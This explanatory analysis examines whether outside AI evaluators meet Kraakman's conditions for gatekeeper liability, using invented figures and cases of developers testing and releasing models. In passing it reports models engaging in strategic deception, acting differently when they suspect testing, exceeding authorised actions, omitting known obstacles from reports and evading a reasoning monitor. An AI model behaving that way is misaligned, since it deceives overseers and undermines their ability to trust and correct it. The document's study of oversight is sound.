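# Do AI evaluators meet the conditions for effective gatekeeper liability?

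## What is gatekeeper liability, and what must hold for it to deter?

A company that trains an advanced AI model could cause more harm than it can pay for. If the model helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, the losses might far exceed the company's assets, and a court could not collect the difference from the company. One possible response is to also hold liable the outside organisation that tested the model and failed to stop its release. Lawyers call this gatekeeper liability. In the 1980s, the American law professor Reinier Kraakman used "gatekeeper" to mean a third party that can prevent another's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. Gatekeeper liability penalises that third party for failing to prevent the wrongdoing.

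Gatekeeper liability falls on a party that is in a position to obstruct a wrong but is neither its main author nor the one who gains most from it. Kurt Lewin used the word "gatekeeper" in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table, as Laidlaw (2010) recounts in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*. Kraakman later applied the term to a kind of liability that lawyers already knew. Accountants and lawyers could be held liable for their clients' frauds, and when Kraakman (1986) set out his theory in *Gatekeepers*, legislators were considering sanctions for employers who hired illegal immigrants. More recently, HSBC paid a fine of $85 million for poor monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing, a case that Huang (2023) uses to introduce the subject in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*.

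### Who tests AI models

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides whether to use or release it. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and complicated a task a model can finish without human help. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether a model will deceive the people in charge of it by hiding what it is doing. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

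Commercial auditors mostly do a different job. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) lists firms such as ORCAA, an algorithmic auditing consultancy that serves companies, regulators and prosecutors, and Credo AI, which sells policy packages for complying with the EU AI Act and technical standards. Much of this work concerns compliance, such as whether a bank's lending model discriminates. Langenbucher calls all such firms "AI-gatekeepers", along with established audit companies and the publicly accredited bodies that certify AI systems. Her usage is wider than Kraakman's, since a firm can monitor compliance without holding anything its client needs.

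In a safety evaluation, the developer usually gives the evaluator access to a model. The evaluator's staff set the model tasks, try to draw out its most dangerous abilities, and report what they found to the developer, which then decides what to do. This testing is mostly voluntary and the developer picks the evaluator, so the evaluator may not be a gatekeeper at all.

### Why reach past the wrongdoer

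In the standard economic account of deterrence, which Huang takes from Gary Becker, a rational wrongdoer compares the gain from misconduct with the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the sanction. A government that wanted to save money on policing could therefore catch few offenders and fine them very heavily. But nobody can pay a fine larger than what they own, and lawyers call a party that cannot pay judgment-proof.

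Some invented figures show how this could work for AI. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $1 billion because it can't pay more than it has. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worth taking for society, but a developer that considered only its own liability would decline it. Raising the damages award to $2 trillion would not change the developer's expected payment. The government could threaten prison or spend more on inspection, but both are expensive. According to Huang, gatekeepers can help at lower cost because they can often see misconduct earlier than the authorities and can withdraw their services before the harm happens.

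Similar reasoning supports vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for the wrongs its employees commit at work. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, surveys the usual argument for it, which is that the employee cannot pay, while the employer can pay and can also monitor and control the employee. This argument fits evaluators poorly. A nonprofit tester has far less money than the large developer whose model it tests, so suing it would add little to what victims could recover. It also has nothing like an employer's authority over the developer, and Kraakman warns that liability is unlikely to reduce accidents when it falls on a party that cannot monitor the one causing them. So if liability for evaluators is worth having, the reason must be that it stops dangerous releases, since it would do little to compensate victims.

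### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman's 1986 article contains a test for when this kind of liability makes sense, and Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes it word for word. It has four parts:

1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter".
2. Private incentives to keep the gate are "missing or inadequate".
3. There are gatekeepers who "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", and this holds "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
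4. Legal rules can induce those gatekeepers to detect misconduct "at reasonable cost".

The requirement of serious, undeterred misconduct is the easiest to accept for AI, given the arithmetic above. But it assumes that the developer breaches a legal duty, and for much of AI development it is unclear what that duty would be.

Private incentives are harder to judge. In the usual theory, which Langenbucher traces in part to Kraakman's earlier article *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984), a gatekeeper gains less than its client does from the client's misconduct and has more to lose. It has built its reputation across many clients, and one scandal can damage its standing with all of them. Where these incentives work well, liability adds little. But Langenbucher also lists ways they can fail. Outsiders may never learn that the gatekeeper made a mistake. One client's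 fees may grow large enough to outweigh the gatekeeper's concern for its reputation. A firm that expects to close soon has no future reputation to protect.

Huang shortens Kraakman's list to efficacy, cost and incentive, and almost reverses its point about incentives. For Huang, a good candidate already has some private reason to act as a gatekeeper, which saves the government the expense of disciplining it. The two versions are compatible if the private incentive exists but is too weak, which is plausibly the case for the nonprofit evaluators. They depend on people believing their results, so they have a strong reason to report accurately, but reputation gives them much less reason to try to stop a release.

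According to Zittrain, Kraakman counted the burden on innocent third parties, as well as the gatekeeper's own expenses, as part of the cost of detection. Huang gives an example from banking, where some banks have left Caribbean countries entirely because they feared penalties for serving money launderers. Such withdrawals can leave ordinary customers without an account. Similarly, an evaluator that fears liability could refuse to clear harmless models. A separate difficulty is how much evaluators are able to detect, however much they spend.

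For AI, the most important condition is that the gatekeeper can reliably prevent misconduct. Gatekeeper liability is less worthwhile when detection is expensive, and partly redundant when gatekeepers already have a good private incentive to take care, but it still has some effect in both cases. If the wrongdoer can go ahead without the gatekeeper, extra care by the gatekeeper cannot affect the outcome.

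Kraakman's wording on this point combines several requirements that are easier to assess separately:

- Withholding. A gatekeeper that "can and will" prevent misconduct must have a service, approval or certificate that the wrongdoer needs in order to proceed, and must be willing to refuse it.
- Bypass. The wrongdoer's preferences must not matter. A developer that would rather skip the test, or release the model in spite of a bad result, has to be unable to do so.
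- Replacement. The wrongdoer's market alternatives must not matter either. A developer must be unable to drop one evaluator and hire another that is more likely to approve.

Liability affects only an evaluator's willingness to refuse approval. An evaluator that might have to pay damages has a stronger reason to refuse, but the threat of damages does not give the evaluator anything the developer needs or close off the developer's other routes to release.

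An order against Facebook shows how a gatekeeper can have one of these powers without the others. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) explains that the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off on the reports that Facebook owed the Commission every two years. The auditor could therefore withhold its approval, and Facebook could not lawfully skip the audit, but the order did not stop Facebook from responding to a refusal by hiring a different auditor. Van Loo compares this with a newer practice in which regulators require large companies to police the smaller firms they deal with, as Facebook does with app developers. Losing access to Facebook may ruin an app developer, so Facebook's threat to stop dealing with it is serious. In both arrangements, the paying client has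 the power. A privately hired AI evaluator's paying client is the AI developer, and in most cases no order even requires the audit.

### Refusing, disclosing and vouching

People use "gatekeeper" for several roles that an evaluator might play, including some that carry no power to stop anything. Zittrain lists whistleblowing, which means disclosing misconduct to the authorities or the public, among the roles a gatekeeper can take on. Van Loo reads Kraakman as contrasting whistleblowers with gatekeepers, who can "prevent misconduct by withholding support". This narrower meaning is more useful here because a refusal directly stops a wrongdoer who needed the cooperation, whereas a disclosure stops nothing unless someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or a court, acts on it.

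Huang shows that this difference also changes how liability works, even without ideal enforcement. Suppose the authorities catch fewer wrongdoers but punish each more harshly, so that overall deterrence stays the same.

When authorities uncover fewer wrongdoers but punish them more heavily, a gatekeeper whose job is to refuse service has less reason to be careful, because fewer of its failures come to light. For a gatekeeper whose job is to report, the effect is uncertain. Its risk of liability also falls, but each report deters more because it exposes the wrongdoer to a heavier punishment. An evaluator that can only report therefore depends on an authority that can impose a serious penalty.

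A third role is vouching. In *Understanding Enron*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee describes "reputational intermediaries", professionals such as auditors and securities analysts who stake their reputations on information that investors cannot easily check. Laidlaw quotes his definition of a gatekeeper as "a reputational intermediary to assure investors as to the quality of the 'signal'" that a company sends. Under this definition, a gatekeeper provides credibility, whether or not anyone needs it to proceed.

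An evaluator may well be a gatekeeper in Coffee's sense but not in Kraakman's. When a developer publishes an outside tester's findings alongside a new model, governments and customers have more reason to believe its safety claims. If the tester declines to vouch for the model, the developer loses that benefit but can still release. The loss might be large if buyers or insurers insisted on an endorsement, but trivial otherwise. Langenbucher argues that in financial markets, reputation disciplines clients most strongly where the law requires them to obtain the gatekeeper's certificate. She also observes that the specialist firms now entering AI compliance lack the established auditors' accumulated reputation, so some have little reputation to put behind an endorsement.

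Kraakman divided gatekeepers into bouncers and chaperones. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, while a chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client and can influence its conduct in subtler ways. An evaluator with staff working inside the developer would have access similar to a chaperone's, but it would still need some power to refuse.

### Strict liability and negligence

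A legislature that wanted to make evaluators liable would have to choose a standard. Under strict liability, a party pays for a harm even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it did not. If an evaluator ran every test that a competent tester would run but still missed a dangerous ability, and the released model then caused a disaster, the evaluator would have to pay under strict liability but not under negligence.

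Langenbucher reviews the arguments for and against strict gatekeeper liability. Under strict liability, courts do not have to work out what reasonable care would have been, which is hard in a technical field. The gatekeeper and its client also cannot bargain away victims' claims, because the victims are not parties to their contract. However, the public may expect a gatekeeper to catch every error when its contract and investigative powers do not allow that, and its potential liability may be too large to insure. Some gatekeepers also cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones and would have to charge both for the risk, a problem that Assaf Hamdani modelled in 2003. Langenbucher concludes that strict gatekeeper liability, as scholars have proposed it for financial markets, is unsuitable for AI.

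Negligence is also hard to apply, because a court needs a benchmark of competent testing and the methods for testing advanced models are new and still changing. An evaluator could struggle to know in advance how much testing would be enough.

Either standard can also discourage a party from looking for problems. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory material that users had posted online. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy to the much more demanding standard of a newspaper publisher, because Prodigy had undertaken to screen what its users posted. The judge acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive to avoid liability. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year,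 but the same incentive could arise in AI testing. If organisations that examine models are liable, and nobody is required to examine models, an organisation could stop examining them to avoid liability.

Kraakman's 1998 survey describes a similar problem inside companies. A strictly liable employer may prevent some misconduct by investigating its staff, but the investigation also produces evidence that can be used against the employer. A negligence rule that penalises failure to monitor can correct this, as can a rule that keeps the results of internal investigations out of court.

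### What liability can change, and what it cannot

A simple formula gives a sense of the sizes involved. It is this reference's own illustration, not Kraakman's, and the numbers in it are invented:

chance of prevention = d × w × (1 − b)

Here d is the chance that the evaluator detects the danger, w is the chance that it refuses approval after detecting it, and b is the chance that the developer proceeds anyway by bypassing or replacing the evaluator.

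| Situation | d | w | b | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| Liability makes the evaluator more careful and firmer | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Evaluator unchanged, developer mostly unable to proceed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 48.6% |

Liability that improved the evaluator this much would be a success by ordinary standards, but it would raise the chance of prevention by less than three percentage points. If b stayed at 0.9, the chance would be only 10% even with a perfect evaluator that detected every danger and always refused. Cutting b to 0.1 while keeping the original evaluator would multiply the chance of prevention by nine.

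Because b covers two escape routes, bypassing testing and finding a more lenient evaluator, closing one does little while the other stays open. Suppose a law made testing compulsory and reduced the chance of bypass to 0.1, but a refused developer still had a 0.8 chance of finding a more lenient evaluator. If the two chances are independent, the developer is stopped only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), and the original evaluator's chance of preventing the release is about 9.7%.

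The formula leaves out two benefits of testing that don't require the evaluator to block anything. After a bad report, a developer may choose to delay the release or add safeguards, and this could be the main benefit when testing is voluntary. A developer that expects a rigorous test may also take more care while building the model. The formula also leaves out the losses from refusing safe models, and it assumes that a test takes place.

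It also treats d, w and b as independent, which they probably are not. An evaluator that refuses more often gives developers more reason to avoid it. If liability raised d to 0.8 and w to 1 but also raised b from 0.9 to 0.95, the chance of prevention would fall to 4%, lower than before the evaluator faced liability.

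## What happens when testing is voluntary?

A listed company must have an outside auditor for its annual accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign them causes the company serious trouble. Most AI developers can release a model without asking any outside evaluator.

Langenbucher argues that AI auditors in general can't gain leverage by withholding cooperation when firms don't have to hire them. A start-up can hire an audit consultancy or do the audit in-house, and an established technology company can rely on its own legal and compliance departments. American law and the EU AI Act rarely require audits, so on her account most AI gatekeepers lack this leverage.

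### Would the market insist on a gatekeeper?

Langenbucher nevertheless expects demand for gatekeepers to grow without a legal requirement. Investors know little about how much effort a company puts into complying with AI law, and business partners cannot tell how it will use AI in its dealings with them. A certificate from an outsider with a reputation to lose helps reassure both groups. A company may also want a gatekeeper for its own protection. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defect would be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, and good documentation makes that presumption easier to rebut. Langenbucher suggests that insurers might also insist on an outside check, but gives no example of one that does.

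She thinks consumers exert less pressure. A company may find it cheaper to sell a worse product and pay for the resulting lawsuits than to pay for a gatekeeper, even in a competitive market. She notes that most jurisdictions have responded to this problem for products such as food and drugs by setting up public bodies to assess them.

Her reply is more convincing for compliance auditors than for safety evaluators. A bank that buys a lending model can face penalties if the model discriminates, so it has good reason to ask for a certificate. But if a model helped someone release a pathogen, most victims would have no dealings with the developer. The developer's customers and investors would bear only a small part of the loss, so they have little reason to pay to prevent it. An insurer that covered such harm would have a stronger reason, at least up to its policy limit.

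There is some evidence that public pressure also increases demand for safety evaluators. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents of AI systems acting improperly. However, this pressure may lead a company to hire an evaluator without making it accept the evaluator's judgement. Langenbucher cites research on companies that use gatekeepers to gain plausible deniability, and a company with that motive would prefer an easy test.

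### What developers have promised

Developers have promised to use outside testers since at least 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

The US government has since arranged to do some of the testing itself. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated arrangements from Joe Biden's presidency. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a wider framework for reviewing advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI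 order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this framework as voluntary too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed promise on September 12, 2026. In an essay that urged the industry to slow down, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports the terms that Amodei offered at Anthropic:

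- The evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.
- They would have the right to publish their findings.
- Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

These terms would let an evaluator investigate and publish, but not veto a release. Critics doubt that the right to publish is secure. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her concern seems reasonable, because a damaging finding about a model's abilities could easily contain proprietary or security-sensitive details.

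Within days, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's commitment is less clear. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, while NPR reports only that he was interested in doing so.

Neither chief executive's statement creates a penalty for breaking it. If Anthropic withdrew an evaluator's access, the evaluator could say so publicly, which would embarrass the company somewhat. A contract with an evaluator might provide a legal remedy, but the two parties could agree to change the contract, and the people an unsafe model might harm would have no say.

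On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. As NPR describes it, the clause on outside assessment covers a company's practices, so a company could plausibly comply by having an outsider review its procedures while releasing models that no outsider had tested.

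The Accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that it was legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that month that Trump would name someone to oversee it. That person could criticise a company that dropped its auditor, but the Accord would give them no legal power to fine the company or stop its next release.

Amodei has asked for much more than this. In a June 2026 essay, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as American aviation authorities can ground an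 unsafe aircraft. Anthropic could not create such an agency alone, but it could promise to wait for an evaluator's approval before releasing a model. The terms Amodei offered in September do not include that promise.

### Shortened tests and missing reports

When testing is voluntary, a developer can also reduce an evaluator's influence by giving it very little time. The best-documented example is the testing of Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, examined Astra before its public release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then, by its own account, received only four.

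SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and SecureBio had a fifth of that. The disclosure shows that the developer could set a deadline far shorter than the evaluators' own standard and still go ahead. It does not show how long any other outside tester had with Astra, or that SecureBio missed anything.

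Short deadlines appear to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says the rush happens because the companies have "all the bargaining power". Both men work for organisations critical of the industry's pace, so their general remarks are weaker evidence than SecureBio's record, which gives specific dates. That record is consistent with what they describe.

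If an evaluator refuses a developer's offer of five days to test a model, the developer can release the model anyway, and the public learns less about it. If the evaluator accepts, the developer can cite an outside test that was too short to be thorough. Liability would give the evaluator more reason to refuse, because it might have to pay for whatever it missed in the time allowed. A developer that badly wanted the test might then offer more time, but one with little interest in it would probably release the model untested by outsiders.

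It is harder to establish that a developer used no outside tester at all. Developers often publish a report called a system card with a new model, and many system cards mention evaluation results, but no common standard governs what developers must disclose about outside tests. If a system card names no outside evaluator, there may have been no outside test. But the developer may also have left a test out, or a government body may have tested the model and kept the results confidential. Counting such system cards would therefore overstate how often developers skip outside testing.

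A reader could also make the opposite mistake and assume that SecureBio had enough time to test, if they saw its name in a system card but didn't see SecureBio's disclosure. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, which makes a shortened test fairly easy to document. But a skipped test produces no report, so good evidence of it would have to come from the developer, or from journalists who had asked the evaluators that would likely have run the test.

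### How liability raises the price of approval

Liability could also make developers less willing to seek testing. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, analyses how the clients of accountants, underwriters, lawyers and other gatekeepers would respond to the cost of liability. A gatekeeper that expects to pay damages will raise its fee to cover them, and a client will pay the fee only while the gatekeeper's approval is worth more to it. If the gatekeeper could identify dangerous clients and charge them more, the higher fee would discourage those clients in particular. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to charge every client for the average risk, and the law-abiding clients may be the ones who leave.

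In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has ten clients and is strictly liable for harm from any model it approves. Nine of the developers have safe models, each of which adds $2 million to the evaluator's expected liability. The tenth has a dangerous model that adds $40 million. The total is $58 million, so an evaluator that cannot tell the models apart must charge each client $5.8 million to break even, leaving aside the cost of testing. Each safe developer pays $3.8 million more than the liability its own model adds. Together they overpay by $34.2 million, which covers the tenth developer's underpayment.

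Now suppose one safe developer values approval at $4 million, perhaps because approval would attract some cautious customers. It would pay $2 million to cover its own expected liability, but not the $5.8 million fee, so it leaves. The remaining nine clients account for $56 million of expected liability, so the fee rises to about $6.2 million. Another safe developer, which values approval at $6 million, would pay the old fee but not the new one, so it leaves as well.

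The process can continue for many steps. In the table below, the nine safe developers value approval at $4, $6, $6.5, $7, $8, $9, $10, $12 and $15 million. At every step, the fee is higher than the lowest remaining value, so another safe developer leaves.

| Safe clients remaining | Fee needed to break even | Lowest value a remaining safe client places on approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $5.8M | $4M |
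| 8 | $6.2M | $6M |
| 7 | $6.8M | $6.5M |
| 6 | $7.4M | $7M |
| 5 | $8.3M | $8M |
| 4 | $9.6M | $9M |
| 3 | $11.5M | $10M |
| 2 | $14.7M | $12M |
| 1 | $21M | $15M |
| 0 | $40M | none left |

According to Langenbucher, Hamdani distinguishes three possible outcomes when gatekeepers cannot sort their clients. Changing the values in the example produces each of them:

- Liability drives out law-abiding clients and leaves the number of wrongdoers unchanged. This happens if the dangerous developer values approval at $50 million, since it will pay even the final fee of $40 million.
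- The market unravels. If the dangerous developer values approval at only $30 million, it leaves too, and the evaluator has no clients.
- Liability has no effect on who takes part. If every developer values approval at more than $5.8 million, they all stay, and the safe developers continue to subsidise the dangerous one.

The example is deliberately simplified. An evaluator that saw nine clients leave might guess that the tenth had the dangerous model. A developer that knew its model was dangerous might also avoid testing, whatever the fee, because it feared what the evaluator would find.

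Voluntary AI testing also differs from Hamdani's setting because a developer can release its model without an evaluator. As Langenbucher quotes his definition, a gatekeeper sells something "necessary for clients wishing to enter a particular market", so a client that cannot afford the gatekeeper has to stay out. This is unfair to a law-abiding client, but it is a success when the client is a wrongdoer. Under voluntary testing, the safe developers in the example would lose only the benefit of an endorsement, which is a smaller harm than exclusion. But if the market for evaluations unravelled completely, all ten models could still reach the public, including the dangerous one, and none would have an outside evaluator's approval.

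### Better testing as a response

Hamdani also recognises that liability gives a gatekeeper a reason to monitor its clients more closely, which can offset the harm from higher fees. Suppose the evaluator in the example could reliably identify the dangerous model by spending an extra $1 million on testing each client. The extra tests would cost $10 million in total and would let the evaluator refuse the one client that accounts for $40 million of its expected liability. If each client paid for its own test, a safe developer would pay $3 million ($1 million for the test and $2 million for its own risk), so the developer that valued approval at $4 million would stay.

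More recent theory also supports this benefit. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that connects firms with users, some of whom suffer harm. If harmful firms can pay for all the damage they cause, the platform need not be liable. If they cannot, making the platform liable for the remaining harm gives it a stronger incentive to raise its prices and audit firms, which can deter the harmful ones. This result depends on the platform's control over access to users, which a firm loses if it will not pay the platform's price. An AI evaluator has no similar control over a developer's customers.

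Better testing also requires the developer's cooperation. An evaluator might be willing to spend another $1 million examining a model, but the money would achieve little if the developer allowed only four days for testing. In the voluntary version of the example, better detection keeps safe developers as clients and protects the evaluator from liability, but it may not keep the dangerous model off the market.

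Some evaluators charge no fee they could raise in response to strict liability. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from access to their models and free computing power. Under strict liability, it might instead ask developers to cover any damages it had to pay, insist on longer tests, or stop giving opinions on whether a model is safe. Each of these would make its services less attractive to developers, much as a higher fee would. A developer's promise to cover damages would also weaken METR's reason to refuse approval, which would undo some of the intended effect of liability.

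A negligence rule would probably drive away fewer clients, because a careful evaluator's fee would only have to cover its testing costs. According to Langenbucher, Hamdani considers negligence the best rule where regulators are perfectly informed. Regulators of advanced AI are far from perfectly informed, and evaluators could still add a large premium to their fees because there is no settled benchmark for careful testing.

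### What a legal requirement would change

Approval would be worth much more to developers if the law required it before release. Suppose the safe developer in the example expects a $300 million profit from its model. Under voluntary testing, approval is worth only $4 million to it, because it can earn nearly all of that profit without it. If the law prohibited release without approval, approval would be worth the full $300 million. The developer would readily pay $5.8 million, so the departures that pushed up the fee would never begin.

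Langenbucher contrasts voluntary gatekeepers with a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, in which the government would require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. This would make Hamdani's original concern about law-abiding clients more serious. A small developer that expected to earn $5 million from a harmless model could not afford a fee of $5.8 million. It would release the model without approval if testing were voluntary, but would have to abandon it if testing were required.

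The fee would still do little to discourage the dangerous developer. If that developer also expected to earn $300 million, it would pay even the $40 million that its model adds to the evaluator's expected liability. Protection would have to come from an evaluator that detected the danger and refused to approve the model. If approval were legally required and no other evaluator would grant it, the developer would lose the full $300 million, but under voluntary testing it loses only the benefit of an endorsement.

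## Can an evaluator stop a release?

An evaluator can refuse to test a developer's model, to report what the tests found, or to let the developer use the evaluator's name. Under Kraakman's test, a refusal matters only if the developer cannot release the model without what the evaluator withholds.

### What an evaluator can refuse

Developers can most easily do without an evaluator's labour. Large developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, and some developers release models that no outside evaluator has helped to test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments that had "no company involvement", all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models before METR published results on them. A developer that loses a specialist's help may understand its model less well, but it can still release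 the model.

An evaluator's report is valuable to a developer because it supports what the developer says about its own model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims. If an evaluator refuses to report, OpenAI loses that additional evidence but still has its own. The refusal may also go unnoticed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI decide whether to include them.

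The evaluator's name lends credibility. Since September 2026, it has also helped the companies that signed the White House Accord show that they are keeping their promise to work with an outside evaluator. If every competent evaluator refused to work with one of these companies, the company would have trouble keeping that promise but could still release its models.

### Apollo's objections to two Claude models

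Two cases at Anthropic show what can happen when an evaluator objects or declines. In May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo reported in *Scheming research* that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against deploying this version internally or publicly.

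Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The released version was later than the one Apollo had tested, and Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's list of its assessments includes only a test of the early version.

This could be a success for outside testing, since Apollo warned about a version of the model and Anthropic did not release that version. But Anthropic did not need Apollo to agree that the fix had worked. Anthropic was also testing successive versions itself and might well have made the same changes without Apollo. The case shows that a developer can take an evaluator's advice seriously and still keep the release decision for itself.

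The second case is a cleaner test of withholding, because in February 2026 Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card explains that Apollo's preliminary tests had found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop.

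Anthropic released the model on February 5 without the experiments. Apollo had not called the model dangerous or asked for a delay, so Anthropic did not defy a warning. Apollo's refusal to provide an assessment meant only that Anthropic's system card had one fewer section. If the law had required Apollo's assessment, Anthropic would have had to wait for the experiments or find another evaluator.

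Both cases are public because Anthropic disclosed them. A more secretive developer could receive the same advice, release the model and leave the advice out of its system card. The known cases therefore probably come from the developers most willing to follow an evaluator's advice.

### When a developer stops itself

Developers sometimes hold models back. On September 28, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

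OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had decided that GPT-6.1 was not good enough to release, but it decided that GPT-6.2 was, despite these regressions.

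OpenAI had made a similar decision a few months earlier. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also tracks signs of misbehaviour while it trains a model, which help it decide whether to continue or modify the training.

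So a bad test result can stop a release when the developer finds the result convincing. Outsiders may have some influence on that judgment. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on methods for detecting deception, and an internal team that uses such methods might halt a model it would otherwise have passed. This influence is valuable, but it is a poor basis for liability because the evaluator has no control over how the developer uses what the evaluator teaches it.

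There appears to be no public case in which an outside evaluator demonstrably delayed a release. Establishing one would require knowing the planned release date, what the evaluator objected to, and whether the objection caused the delay. Developers seldom publish any of this, so some delays may have gone unnoticed, particularly short ones, such as an extra week to fix a problem that an evaluator had reported.

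### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

Embedded evaluators might have more influence, since they work inside the company while it is still making decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
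|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success) | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
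| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the largest announced team. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion in training, testing and internal use, and assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data and can query unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

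METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the one training run and within agreed access and resources, according to the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot is planned to last six weeks from early December 2026, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce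 will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

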